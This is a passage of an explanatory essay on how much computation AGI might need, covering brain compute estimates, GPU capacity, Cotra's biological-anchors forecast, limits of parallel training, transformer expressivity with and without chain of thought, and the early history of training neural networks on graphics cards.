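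Byrnes objects that Dettmers's calculation pairs every synapse with every branch, although most synapses are on some other branch. For one neuron, that makes 2.5 million pairs. A program that processed each synapse once and then added up the results branch by branch would need only about 10,250 steps. Byrnes would also update a running record of the neuron's state instead of combining five past moments with five others, as Dettmers does. In addition, most synapses are silent at any given time. Accounting for all three points lowers the total about 50,000-fold, to roughly 2 × 10¹⁶, which is within Carlsmith's range. Byrnes meant this only as a criticism and asked readers not to treat the result as his own estimate.

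Ten thousand synapses per neuron is also hard to reconcile with Dettmers's own description of the brain. He says that 50 billion of its 86 billion neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, with about 15 inputs each.

Dettmers calls his figure a lower bound because it omits protein signalling and gene regulation. He considers it "rather arrogant" to expect better algorithms than the brain's. Brains use so much energy that natural selection would have favoured less wasteful ones, and he argues that animals have about as many neurons as they can feed. This is a reasonable argument against assuming that much of the brain's activity is useless. But that selection happened in living cells, and a design that suits slow cells may be wasteful on a fast chip. Dettmers also attributes almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, but Byrnes thinks the cerebellum mostly compensates for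 how slowly neurons send signals, which a chip would not need to do.

### One graphics card and one brain

Byrnes compared the brain with Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card when he wrote in January 2023. Newer chips are faster, but the comparison still shows where the difficulties are. He gave a 75% probability that a single card could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once people had spent a few years making the program efficient.

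The card performs up to 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is close to Byrnes's upper bound and to Moravec's 1998 estimate for the brain. In *When will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, Moravec (1998) forecast that affordable machines would match human intellect by the 2020s, and by his own estimate, affordable hardware was powerful enough by then. Matching Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 12 cards, matching the top of his mechanistic range would take about 1,200, and matching Dettmers's estimate would take 13 million.

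Memory may be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. The card holds 24 GB. Byrnes first compared the brain with the language model GPT-3 and estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to 100 GB and that it contained a hundred times as much general knowledge as a person, so a person's general knowledge would take up 1 GB. If about a tenth of the cortex stores such knowledge, the whole cortex stores 10 GB. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word, and Byrnes raised his limit to 100 GB. He did not lower his 75%, although 100 GB would not fit on the card.

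The memory requirement could also be far larger. If a program must keep one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it needs 100 terabytes, or the memory of about 4,200 cards. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich could not store his brain simulation's 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so the program had to rebuild the simulated anatomy at every time step.

Memory bandwidth raises the same question about synapses. The card can read about 10¹² bytes a second, enough to read 10 GB a hundred times a second, or 100 GB ten times. One of Byrnes's readers objected that the card gets near its peak FLOP/s only when it applies each number it fetches to many inputs at once. A single mind thinking one thought at a time might use each number only once before the card has to fetch the next. At one byte per operation, 10¹⁴ operations a second would need the bandwidth of 100 cards.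 Byrnes replied that a good program would not have to read everything it knows, because most of a person's knowledge is dormant at any moment. He says this is why people sometimes need a hint to remember something. So the number of cards depends heavily on whether an AGI has to copy the brain's wiring or only do the same work.

The card uses up to about 450 watts, while the brain uses 20. Even so, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 12 cards costs a little over 50 cents an hour, well below wages in any developed country. Electricity for the 4,200 cards in the synapse-by-synapse case costs about $190 an hour, so an AGI that needed that many would not meet any definition that requires it to work at human cost. Dettmers's 13 million cards would need nearly six gigawatts, about as much as six large nuclear reactors produce.

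### From running to training

According to Carlsmith, training the image classifier ResNet-152 took about a billion times as much compute as labelling one picture with it.

In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work to forecast when people could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), she first estimated how much compute the brain uses. She then estimated how much compute it would take to train a neural network that uses as much when running, and adjusted for better algorithms. Finally, she projected computer prices and AI budgets to find when someone could pay for the training.

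The step from running to training leaves a great deal of room for judgment. The cost depends on how many examples the network needs, and on how long it must work on each one before it learns whether it did well. Cotra called this length the horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that a network runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and needs a trillion examples:

- With a horizon of one second, training takes 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice what xAI used for Grok 4.
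- With a horizon of one hour, it takes 3.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.
- With a horizon of one year, it takes about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The same estimate of the brain therefore gives amounts of training computation that differ by a factor of thirty million. Cotra took a weighted average of several "anchors", including short, medium and long horizons. Another anchor was the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history. She counted only nematode worms for this anchor because other animals added almost nothing to the total.

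Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Cotra's whole method was wrong. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, a change that a steady yearly rate of progress would not have captured. If no one knows what algorithm an AGI will use, the brain's figures are little help in estimating how much computation that algorithm will need. This objection doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence could probably run a human-level mind on a 286, a chip from 1982. That estimate seems too low even on generous assumptions, since a few operations on every pixel of a live video would already exceed the chip's speed.

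Cotra's central forecast for transformative AI fell in the 2050s, which Alexander now considers about twenty years too late. He finds she was nearly right about spending and the price of compute, but badly wrong about algorithms. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated about 200%, a tripling. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, assumed progress would be slower for transformative AI, and acknowledged doing very little research on the subject.

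"Effective compute", which is the available compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Alexander says AGI was about twelve orders of magnitude away in 2020. Covering that distance takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. John Crox, a reviewer, put the new rates into an updated version of researcher Tom Davidson's model, and its forecast moved to 2030.

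Alexander regards this as a partial vindication of Cotra, but it tests only how fast effective compute grew. Cotra used biology to estimate how much compute an AGI needs, and nobody can check that estimate until someone has built one. Alexander says her anchors fit how far AI still seems to have to go, but that distance is only an impression. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, treats the compute requirement as the hard part and notes that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised the model but replaced its biological anchors with his own estimates.

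Yudkowsky's objection is equally hard to settle. Alexander sees no new paradigm so far, only a jump around 2024, when models began to use more computation while answering. But an approach that keeps improving predictably could still need a new idea to reach AGI.

If Carlsmith's range is right, computers have for years done arithmetic fast enough to run an AGI. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, more than the top of his mechanistic range. This is good evidence that computers are not too slow to run an AGI, provided they also have enough memory and bandwidth. It does not show that anyone could have trained or written the program.

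Matching the brain's FLOP/s is a poor guide to how much computation it would take to train AGI. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first twenty years. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took around 10²³ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 800 times as much as the brain's first twenty years. If 6 × 10²³ FLOP were enough with any learning method, laboratories would have had AGI several years ago. The brain may have a better way of learning, or it may be born with much of what it needs because of evolution, and an estimate of its FLOP/s cannot distinguish between these explanations.

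## What can parallel machines do that a single processor cannot?

Two machines can have the same FLOP/s even if one does its operations one after another and the other does them all at once. The brain works mostly in parallel. A neuron takes milliseconds to respond, while a modern processor takes less than a nanosecond per step, but the brain has billions of neurons working at the same time. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that "parallelism itself presents no advantages", although he agreed that machines with many processors can be much faster than any single one.

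### One processor in place of many

A computer can simulate any other machine. To imitate a thousand processors, a single processor keeps a record of what each has in memory. It carries out the first step of all thousand in turn, then the second, and so on. It gets the same answer but takes about a thousand times as long, provided it has as much memory as the thousand had together. McCarthy observed that people who invent new kinds of machines in the hope that they will be intelligent usually simulate them on an ordinary computer first, and then come to doubt that the machines are worth building.

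With enough time and memory, one processor can do whatever many can, but it can take very long. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, then a half-second glance takes 5 × 10¹⁴ operations. A processor that did three billion operations a second, one at a time, would need about 46 hours for it. That is too slow for a car that has to detect pedestrians.

To match the brain's estimated rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a single processor working in sequence would have to finish each operation in 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Light travels only 0.3 micrometres in that time, less than the length of a typical bacterium, so a machine that fast has to be parallel. Moravec assumed this in 1976, and two of the six sections of his essay are about how to wire many small computers together and program them.

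A single processor can always do the work of a thousand processors in about a thousand times the time. However, splitting a single processor's work among a thousand often doesn't make it a thousand times faster, because some steps need the results of earlier steps.

### The hundred-step argument

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued from the slowness of neurons that the brain must work in few sequential steps, with a very large number of operations running in parallel at each step. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and people can recognise a face or a word in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain therefore has time for only about a hundred steps in a row, while conventional AI programs ran through millions of instructions.

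This is a good argument about the form of the computation, but we can infer little from it about the amount. Billions of neurons may be active in each of the hundred steps, and a neuron that combines thousands of inputs does far more in one step than a processor does in one instruction. The argument doesn't contradict McCarthy either, since one processor could work through the hundred steps neuron by neuron.

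The argument also applies only to what people do quickly. At five milliseconds a step, an hour of thought allows 720,000 consecutive steps. Nobody multiplies two ten-digit numbers at a glance, but most people can do it with a pencil, because they write down each intermediate result and use it in the next step.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how severely a few sequential steps can limit a parallel machine. Suppose a job takes one unit of time on one processor, and a fraction p of it can be divided evenly among N processors. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before, and the divided part takes p/N. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

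speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/N]

If 95% of a 20-hour job can run in parallel, the remaining hour must run sequentially. With 1,000 processors, the parallel 19 hours shrink to 68 seconds, so the job takes an hour and 68 seconds, a speed-up of 19.6 times. A million processors would save only another 68 seconds. The speed-up can never exceed 20 times, because adding processors doesn't shorten the sequential hour.

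John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, replied in 1988 that people rarely buy a larger machine to do the same job. A weather service that gets a thousand times as many processors will use them to produce a more detailed forecast in the same time. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while the sequential part, such as reading in the data, may hardly grow.

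Gustafson therefore measured the fraction p on the parallel machine. If a job takes an hour on 1,000 processors and 95% of that hour is parallel work, one processor would need 3 minutes for the sequential part and 57,000 minutes for the rest. That is nearly 40 days, or 950 times as long. His formula is:

speed-up = (1 − p) + pN

| Processors | Same job, 95% parallel (Amdahl) | Job grows to fill the machine (Gustafson) |
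|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |

Both formulas are correct, but they apply to different situations. Gustafson's has mostly applied to AI laboratories, since they use larger machines to train larger models on more data. Amdahl's applies when someone wants a particular answer sooner.

### How laboratories divide a training run

A training step starts with a batch of examples, which for a language model are pieces of text made up of tokens (words or parts of words). The network passes the batch through its layers in order, then works backwards through them to find the gradient, which gives which direction to change each weight to reduce the error. After the weights change, the next step begins.

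Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, describe four ways to share this work among chips:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips has a copy of the whole model and processes its own part of the batch. The groups then add up their gradients, so that every copy makes the same adjustment. Each copy has to receive about two numbers for every weight at every step, or 200 billion numbers for a model with 100 billion weights.
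- In tensor parallelism, the chips divide the table of weights inside each layer. Each chip computes part of the layer's result, and they combine the parts before the next layer can start. This takes a lot of communication, but because the chips can cut the table both ways, four times as many chips cause only about twice as much traffic.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers and pass results along like workers on an assembly line.
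- Expert parallelism is for models whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, or "experts". Each token goes only to the expert that a small routing program picks for it, and the experts can be on different chips.

The waiting problem is most obvious in pipelines. If a batch goes through eight groups of chips in one piece, only one group is busy at any moment, so each chip is idle seven-eighths of the time. Engineers reduce this by cutting the batch into smaller pieces. With s groups and m pieces, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle for (s − 1)/(s − 1 + m) of the time. For eight groups, that is 47% with 8 pieces and 11% with 56. A schedule from 2024 removes the idle time once there are at least 2s − 1 pieces (15 for eight groups) by postponing calculations that no other chip is waiting for.

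Large training runs combine these methods, but the tenth layer still can't start until the ninth has finished, and the second step can't start until the first has adjusted the weights. To use more chips without making the run longer, a laboratory has to put more work into each step, most simply by using a larger batch.

### How large can a batch be?

Larger batches eventually stop helping. A gradient from a few examples is mostly noise, so averaging over twice as many gives a noticeably better direction. When batches are very large, any two random ones give almost the same direction, so doubling the size doubles the work but barely improves the result.

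McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Let S be the number of steps a run takes to reach some level of performance, and E the number of examples it processes. Sₘᵢₙ is the fewest steps that could be enough, with enormous batches, and Eₘᵢₙ is the fewest examples, with tiny ones. Then:

(S/Sₘᵢₙ − 1) × (E/Eₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is Eₘᵢₙ/Sₘᵢₙ. A run at that size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Suppose a model needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens, which makes the critical batch size a million tokens:

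| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |
| 100 million | 10,100 | 1.01 trillion |

If the number of chips grows with the batch size, each step takes about the same time. The first tenfold increase in chips then makes training 5.5 times faster and uses less than twice as much computation. The second makes it only 1.8 times faster and uses 5.5 times as much computation. The third saves 8% of the remaining time and uses nine times as much computation.

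McCandlish and colleagues derived the formula from simplifying assumptions that they call unfounded, but it fitted most of their training runs well. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers to at least 10 million observations for a system that played the team version of the video game Dota 2. They could predict this size to within about a factor of ten by measuring how noisy the gradient was.

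The results are fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to train an AGI on many chips. Harder tasks generally had larger critical batch sizes, and for a given task the size typically grew tenfold or more during training as the model improved. So the tasks that need the most computation may also be the easiest to split across chips. But the only language model tested was a small network of an older type, so the experiments didn't establish the exact rate of growth for modern models, and the number of chips that can usefully train one depends heavily on that rate.

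### When moving data takes longer than arithmetic

Chips also have to exchange data, and cutting the work into smaller pieces makes this harder. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows takes about n³ multiplications, but the tables contain only about n² numbers. If n halves, the arithmetic falls to an eighth and the data only to a quarter, so each number a chip fetches is used in half as many multiplications. Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that for tables smaller than about 900 by 900, its speed is limited by how fast it can fetch data.

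In a simulation that searches for the best way to divide a three-month training run among chips, utilisation starts to drop at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with H100s and ordinary networks. That is 40 times what xAI used for Grok 4. More chips still help beyond that point, but each adds less. Faster network equipment already on sale in 2024 would raise the threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP.

Latency, the delay before a result is available however little data there is, sets a harder limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for a chip to do even a tiny multiplication of tables and pass on the result. Their typical model has 100 blocks of layers, and each block needs two such multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. The limit then follows in a few lines:

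- One step takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
- Three months have room for about 2.2 billion steps.
- With 4 million tokens in a batch, the model can process about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
- At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per weight, the model can have about 4 × 10¹⁴ weights.
- Training it takes 6 FLOP per weight per token, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

No number of extra chips would allow a three-month training run to exceed the latency limit. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, utilisation would start to fall after a little over two years, and training runs would reach the latency limit after between six and seven years.

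However, both limits depend heavily on the assumptions. The latency limit rises with the square of the batch size, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that batches grow by a factor of only about three for each thousandfold increase in training compute. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported growth closer to tenfold. At that rate, utilisation stays high up to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. They expect much less from better networks, perhaps two orders of magnitude at most. The simulation also makes some generous assumptions, such as that chips never break down.

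Laboratories may run out of money before they reach the latency limit. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The leading language models are transformers, which suit parallel chips well because they process all the words of their input at once. During training the whole text is already available, so a transformer can predict every word at the same time, each from the words before it, while an older recurrent network has to read the words one by one. Processing more examples at once, in a larger batch, also helps with training, but it doesn't help a model answer a single hard question.

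Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers' parallelism limits which problems they can solve. They compared transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path through it. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, with the number of gates growing no faster than a power of the length. Longer inputs may therefore need wider circuits, but not deeper ones. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers immediately. This holds for any number of weights, provided that the transformer's numbers are short compared with its input.

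For example, suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a transformer has to work out from a list of swaps where the ball ends up. Theorists believe that no fixed depth is enough for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it.

But much of this problem can be done in parallel, because two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups. A parallel machine can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, getting through 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. The depth it needs still grows with the list, but very slowly. If a transformer with 100 layers needed four for each round, it could manage 25 rounds, or over 30 million swaps, so the theorem would still be true but would hardly matter in practice.

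Other problems have no known shortcut like this. One is deciding whether a large set of rules of the form "if A and B are true, then C is true" contains a contradiction. Each rule's conclusion may be a premise of the next rule, so the chain can be as long as the list.

Merrill and Sabharwal's result concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a large transformer could still solve short cases of all these problems. The claims about particular problems also depend on conjectures in complexity theory that most experts believe but nobody has proved. Chiang (2024) showed in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* that the limit holds even if the transformer's numbers are far more precise than is practical. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They add that the restriction might even make learning easier, though they have no evidence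 for that.

### Writing out the steps

The 2022 theorem does not cover transformers that take their own output as input, as chatbots do. A language model produces one token, adds it to the text, and processes the text again to produce the next. If it writes out intermediate steps before its answer (a chain of thought), each token can depend on all the earlier ones. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can do a calculation 100,000 layers deep.

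In the ball-and-cups problem, the model can write down the ball's position after each swap. It then needs only the last position and the next swap to work out the new one, and a few layers are enough for that.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much the extra steps add. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that it helps with. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the game with the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve every problem in the class P, including the rules problem, and no others. P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power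 of the input's length.

The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including what it wrote and how it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer looks back to the last time the machine wrote there. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that with no limit on the number of tokens, the transformer can imitate any Turing machine.

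This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also used an idealised transformer that differs slightly from the standard one. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar conclusion for numbers of fixed precision, and in their experiments chains of thought helped transformers with few layers on inherently serial problems. A model can also work without writing words, by running its layers repeatedly on its own internal results. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a "looped" transformer can do any deterministic calculation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

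Writing tokens one after another adds depth to a model's computation, but it takes time that more chips can't save. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a chain of a million tokens takes nearly three hours. A thousand times as many chips could run a thousand such chains at once, but they could not finish one in ten seconds.

The same delay can slow training, because laboratories now train models partly on answers the models write themselves. Suppose each answer has 100,000 tokens and the laboratory waits for a whole batch before it adjusts the weights. Each step then takes about 17 minutes, so fewer than 8,000 steps fit into three months, compared with the 2.2 billion in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency limit. Laboratories can reduce the wait by starting new answers before the old ones have finished, but then the model learns from answers written by slightly older versions of itself.

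### The serial scaling hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) claims that progress on many important problems requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. The paper compares many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one. The total work may be the same, but several people can fill in different squares of the easy puzzles at once, while each square in the hard puzzle depends on the others.

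They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. The game with the cups is parallel by this definition. Their examples of serial problems include predicting how colliding particles move, choosing actions in a changing environment, and answering mathematical questions. For particles, they argue that colliding billiard balls can, in principle, imitate any computer, so a general shortcut for predicting the balls would be a shortcut for every computation.

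This claim is about the worst case. Hardly any real collection of particles is arranged to work as a computer, and Liu and colleagues accept that a parallel method may handle most practical cases or give a good enough approximation. Their argument about mathematics has a similar weakness. They point out that a school arithmetic problem is a network of calculations, and that evaluating such networks is inherently serial in general. But a school problem has perhaps ten steps, and a neural network with a hundred layers might do all ten without outputting any intermediate results.

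The experimental evidence is more persuasive than the theory. In one experiment, a network that controlled a simulated humanoid did better with 8 layers of 256 units than with 4 layers of 4,096, even though the wider version had roughly a hundred times as many weights. In another, language models answering mathematics questions under a fixed token budget did better with one long chain of thought than with many short ones followed by a vote. Voting is a poor use of parallelism, though, because the separate attempts don't exchange any information.

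Liu and colleagues also prove that some methods that look sequential add little depth. Diffusion models, which most image generators use, start from noise and remove it over many rounds. If the network that removes the noise is limited to TC⁰, then under certain conditions so is the whole process, however many rounds it runs. In practice, image quality stops improving after about 300 rounds.

Liu and colleagues argue that if the hypothesis is right, hardware needs faster clocks and less delay in moving data, in addition to more parallel processors. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) reports that training a model that must process its data in order is close to the worst case for current hardware. The chips spent most of their time waiting for memory and for small tasks to start. Some engineering could reduce this overhead, but little else could be done about the time that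 longer sequences take.

### Do these limits matter for AGI?

These theorems show that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot solve every case of certain problems exactly and immediately. That does not show that a transformer cannot be an AGI, because people can't solve them that way either. By Feldman and Ballard's argument, a person who answers at a glance has time for about a hundred steps. People get past that limit as language models do, by taking longer and writing down intermediate results.

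Current chips also seem fast enough at sequential work to keep up with a person. If each multiplication and its communication together take 9 microseconds, a group of chips can do about 110,000 multiplications in a row each second, while a chain of neurons can do a few hundred steps. The two kinds of step are not equivalent, but the chips could take hundreds of steps for each neural step and still keep up. An AGI might need a recurrent design that is slow to train on present hardware, but the theorems are no particular reason to expect that, since chains of thought already supply the missing depth.

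The limits matter more after somebody builds an AGI. The chips that trained it might run 60,000 copies, as in the earlier example of a hardware overhang, and those copies could work on 60,000 separate problems at once. But if 5% of the work on one problem has to be done one step at a time, all 60,000 together would solve it only about 20 times as fast as one copy.

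## How did GPUs change what learning methods could achieve?

A computer can do most of a neural network's arithmetic in parallel, but until the late 2000s researchers trained nearly all their networks on ordinary central processors (CPUs), which have only a few cores. Between 2008 and 2010 several groups began training them on graphics cards made for video games. In 2012 a network trained on two of these cards won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin. Its main ideas were over twenty years old, so the episode is a good test of whether slow machines can delay the success of good ideas.

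### One layer on a graphics card

Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a simple function. The sum for unit j on example n is:

sⱼₙ = wⱼ₁x₁ₙ + wⱼ₂x₂ₙ + wⱼ₃x₃ₙ + …

Here wⱼ₁ is the unit's weight for the first input, and x₁ₙ is that input's value in example n. The weights form one table and the examples form another, so computing every sum means multiplying the two tables. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units and processes 100 examples at once, there are 100,000 sums, each with 1,000 multiplications. No sum depends on another, so a machine with 100,000 arithmetic units could work on all of them at once. Working backwards through the layer to find the gradient takes two more table multiplications.

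Drawing a frame of a video game is similar, because a graphics card can work out the colour of each pixel separately. CPU designers use much of the chip to store recently used data and control the order of instructions, which helps a single task finish quickly. GPU designers use more of the chip for arithmetic, as Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) explain in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. The card they used, Nvidia's GTX 280, had 240 small processors in 30 groups of eight. When one batch of calculations is waiting for data, the card switches to another that is ready.

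The main difficulty is moving data to the processors. Each group of eight processors has 16 kilobytes of very fast memory. All the groups share a gigabyte on the card, which they can read about a tenth as fast, and anything in the computer's main memory has to cross a slower link first. Raina and colleagues report that multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 tables took about 20 milliseconds, and that only 0.5% of this was arithmetic. That percentage must be too low, because doing the required 2 billion operations in a tenth of a millisecond would take about 20 times the card's peak speed. At peak speed the arithmetic takes about 2 milliseconds, a tenth of the total, so copying could still have taken up to nine-tenths of the time.

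Raina and colleagues therefore kept the weights on the card throughout training and copied the examples over in large groups. A program also runs faster if it uses each number many times once the number is in fast memory. Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, did this for convolutional networks, which apply the same small table of weights, called a filter, all over a picture. Their filters covered 8 × 8 pixels and moved two pixels at a time, so each filter covered a given pixel in 16 positions. The program applied eight filters at once and so used each pixel 16 × 8 = 128 times per load. The card's arithmetic, rather than its memory bandwidth, then limited the program's speed.

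### The first programs

Until 2007, programmers who wanted to use a graphics card for anything besides graphics had to write the calculation as drawing operations. Researchers ran small neural networks on cards this way in 2005 and 2006. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) describes the speed-ups as "relatively modest". In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its cards in a language similar to C.

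One of the first machine learning programs to use CUDA was for support vector machines, then a leading rival of neural networks. A support vector machine finds a boundary between two classes of examples and classifies a new example by comparing it with the training examples that define the boundary. Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer (2008), in *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*, used a $300 graphics card and gave each training example its own thread, or sequence of instructions. Training time on 561,012 examples fell from over 18 hours to 34 minutes. Accuracy did not improve. On all five data sets compared, the GPU program and a standard CPU program classified the same number of test examples correctly, because both solved the same mathematical problem.

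Raina and colleagues worked on deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from examples without labels. The published networks they listed had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights. They wanted to train networks with 100 million, and a graphics card cut the training time for a four-layer network of that size from several weeks to about a day. They also sped up sparse coding, a method that describes each picture as a combination of a few building blocks, such as pen strokes. It ran 5 to 15 times faster, partly because they had designed a new algorithm for the card. Their experiments measured running time, so they did not show whether the larger networks would recognise anything better.

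Cireşan and colleagues did use the extra speed to improve accuracy. They worked with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Other researchers had been getting better results on it with increasingly complicated methods. Cireşan's team went back to the plainest kind of network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and trained it with ordinary back-propagation, the standard way of calculating the gradient. Earlier results suggested that adding layers to such networks didn't help, but the team suspected that the networks only needed more training.

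Their best network had 12 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours on a GTX 280. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous record was 39, and a difference of four digits could easily be luck. A more informative comparison is with an earlier plain network, which had one hidden layer of 800 units and made 70 errors. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) later reduced the errors to 31 with a committee of such networks, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*.

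The result depended on varied training images as well as the network's size. Before each pass through the images, the program rotated, stretched and bent them at random, so the same picture rarely appeared twice. Without these distortions, a network with 12 million weights could probably have memorised the 60,000 digits. Adding layers did not always help. A network with nine hidden layers trained for almost as long as the best one but made 44 errors.

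Cireşan and colleagues estimated that the GPU made training 40 times faster. Without it, their best network would have taken 191 days to train, and all five networks in their experiment would have taken about 19 months instead of 15 days. A slower computer would have reached the same result eventually, as McCarthy had said, but few researchers would spend that long on an idea that earlier experiments had made look unpromising.

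### Were the cards really a hundred times faster?

A speed-up depends as much on the CPU program as on the card:

| Program | Card | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catanzaro and colleagues, training | GeForce 8800 GTX | Standard program on a two-core CPU | 9–35 |
| Catanzaro and colleagues, classifying | GeForce 8800 GTX | Standard program | 81–138 |
| Catanzaro and colleagues, classifying | GeForce 8800 GTX | Their own tuned CPU program | 5–24 |
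| Raina and colleagues, fully connected layers | GTX 280 | Tuned matrix routines on two cores | 13–73 |
| Scherer and Behnke | GTX 285 | A single thread on a four-core CPU | 95–115 |
| Cireşan and colleagues | GTX 280 | CPU version of the same routines | 40 |

A group at Intel thought such comparisons were unfair to CPUs. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) took 14 common calculations, including matrix multiplication and convolution, and tuned each for both a GTX 280 and Intel's latest Core i7. The GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average. On the calculation with the largest gap, it was about 14 times faster, according to CDRinfo's *Intel Claims GPUs Are Only Up To 14 Times Faster Than CPUs*.

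Intel sold CPUs, so it had an obvious interest in this result. It also compared its latest processor with a card that Raina and colleagues had already used the year before. But Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues (2010) at Georgia Tech were similarly sceptical in *On the limits of GPU acceleration*. They tuned three scientific computations for both kinds of chip and called their paper a small "wet blanket" on the enthusiasm for GPUs.

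The GPU researchers' own measurements partly support Intel's objection. When Catanzaro and colleagues classified MNIST digits, the standard program took 270 seconds, their tuned CPU program took 9.5, and the GPU took 2. Better CPU programming made the task about 28 times faster, and using the GPU made it only about 5 times faster again.

In experiments by Raina and colleagues, the GPU was 16 times faster than the CPU on a medium-sized network and 73 times faster on the largest. They attributed the increase to large tables being easier to process in parallel. However, their timings show that the GPU spent about the same time per weight on both networks, while the CPU took nearly four times as long per weight on the largest. If the CPU had kept its pace from the medium-sized network, the GPU would have been about 19 times faster on the largest.

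Scherer and Behnke used only one thread on a processor with four cores. CPUs of the time also had instructions that could process four numbers at once. If their program didn't use those instructions, perfect use of them and all four cores could have made it up to 16 times faster, which would have cut the graphics card's speed advantage to about sevenfold.

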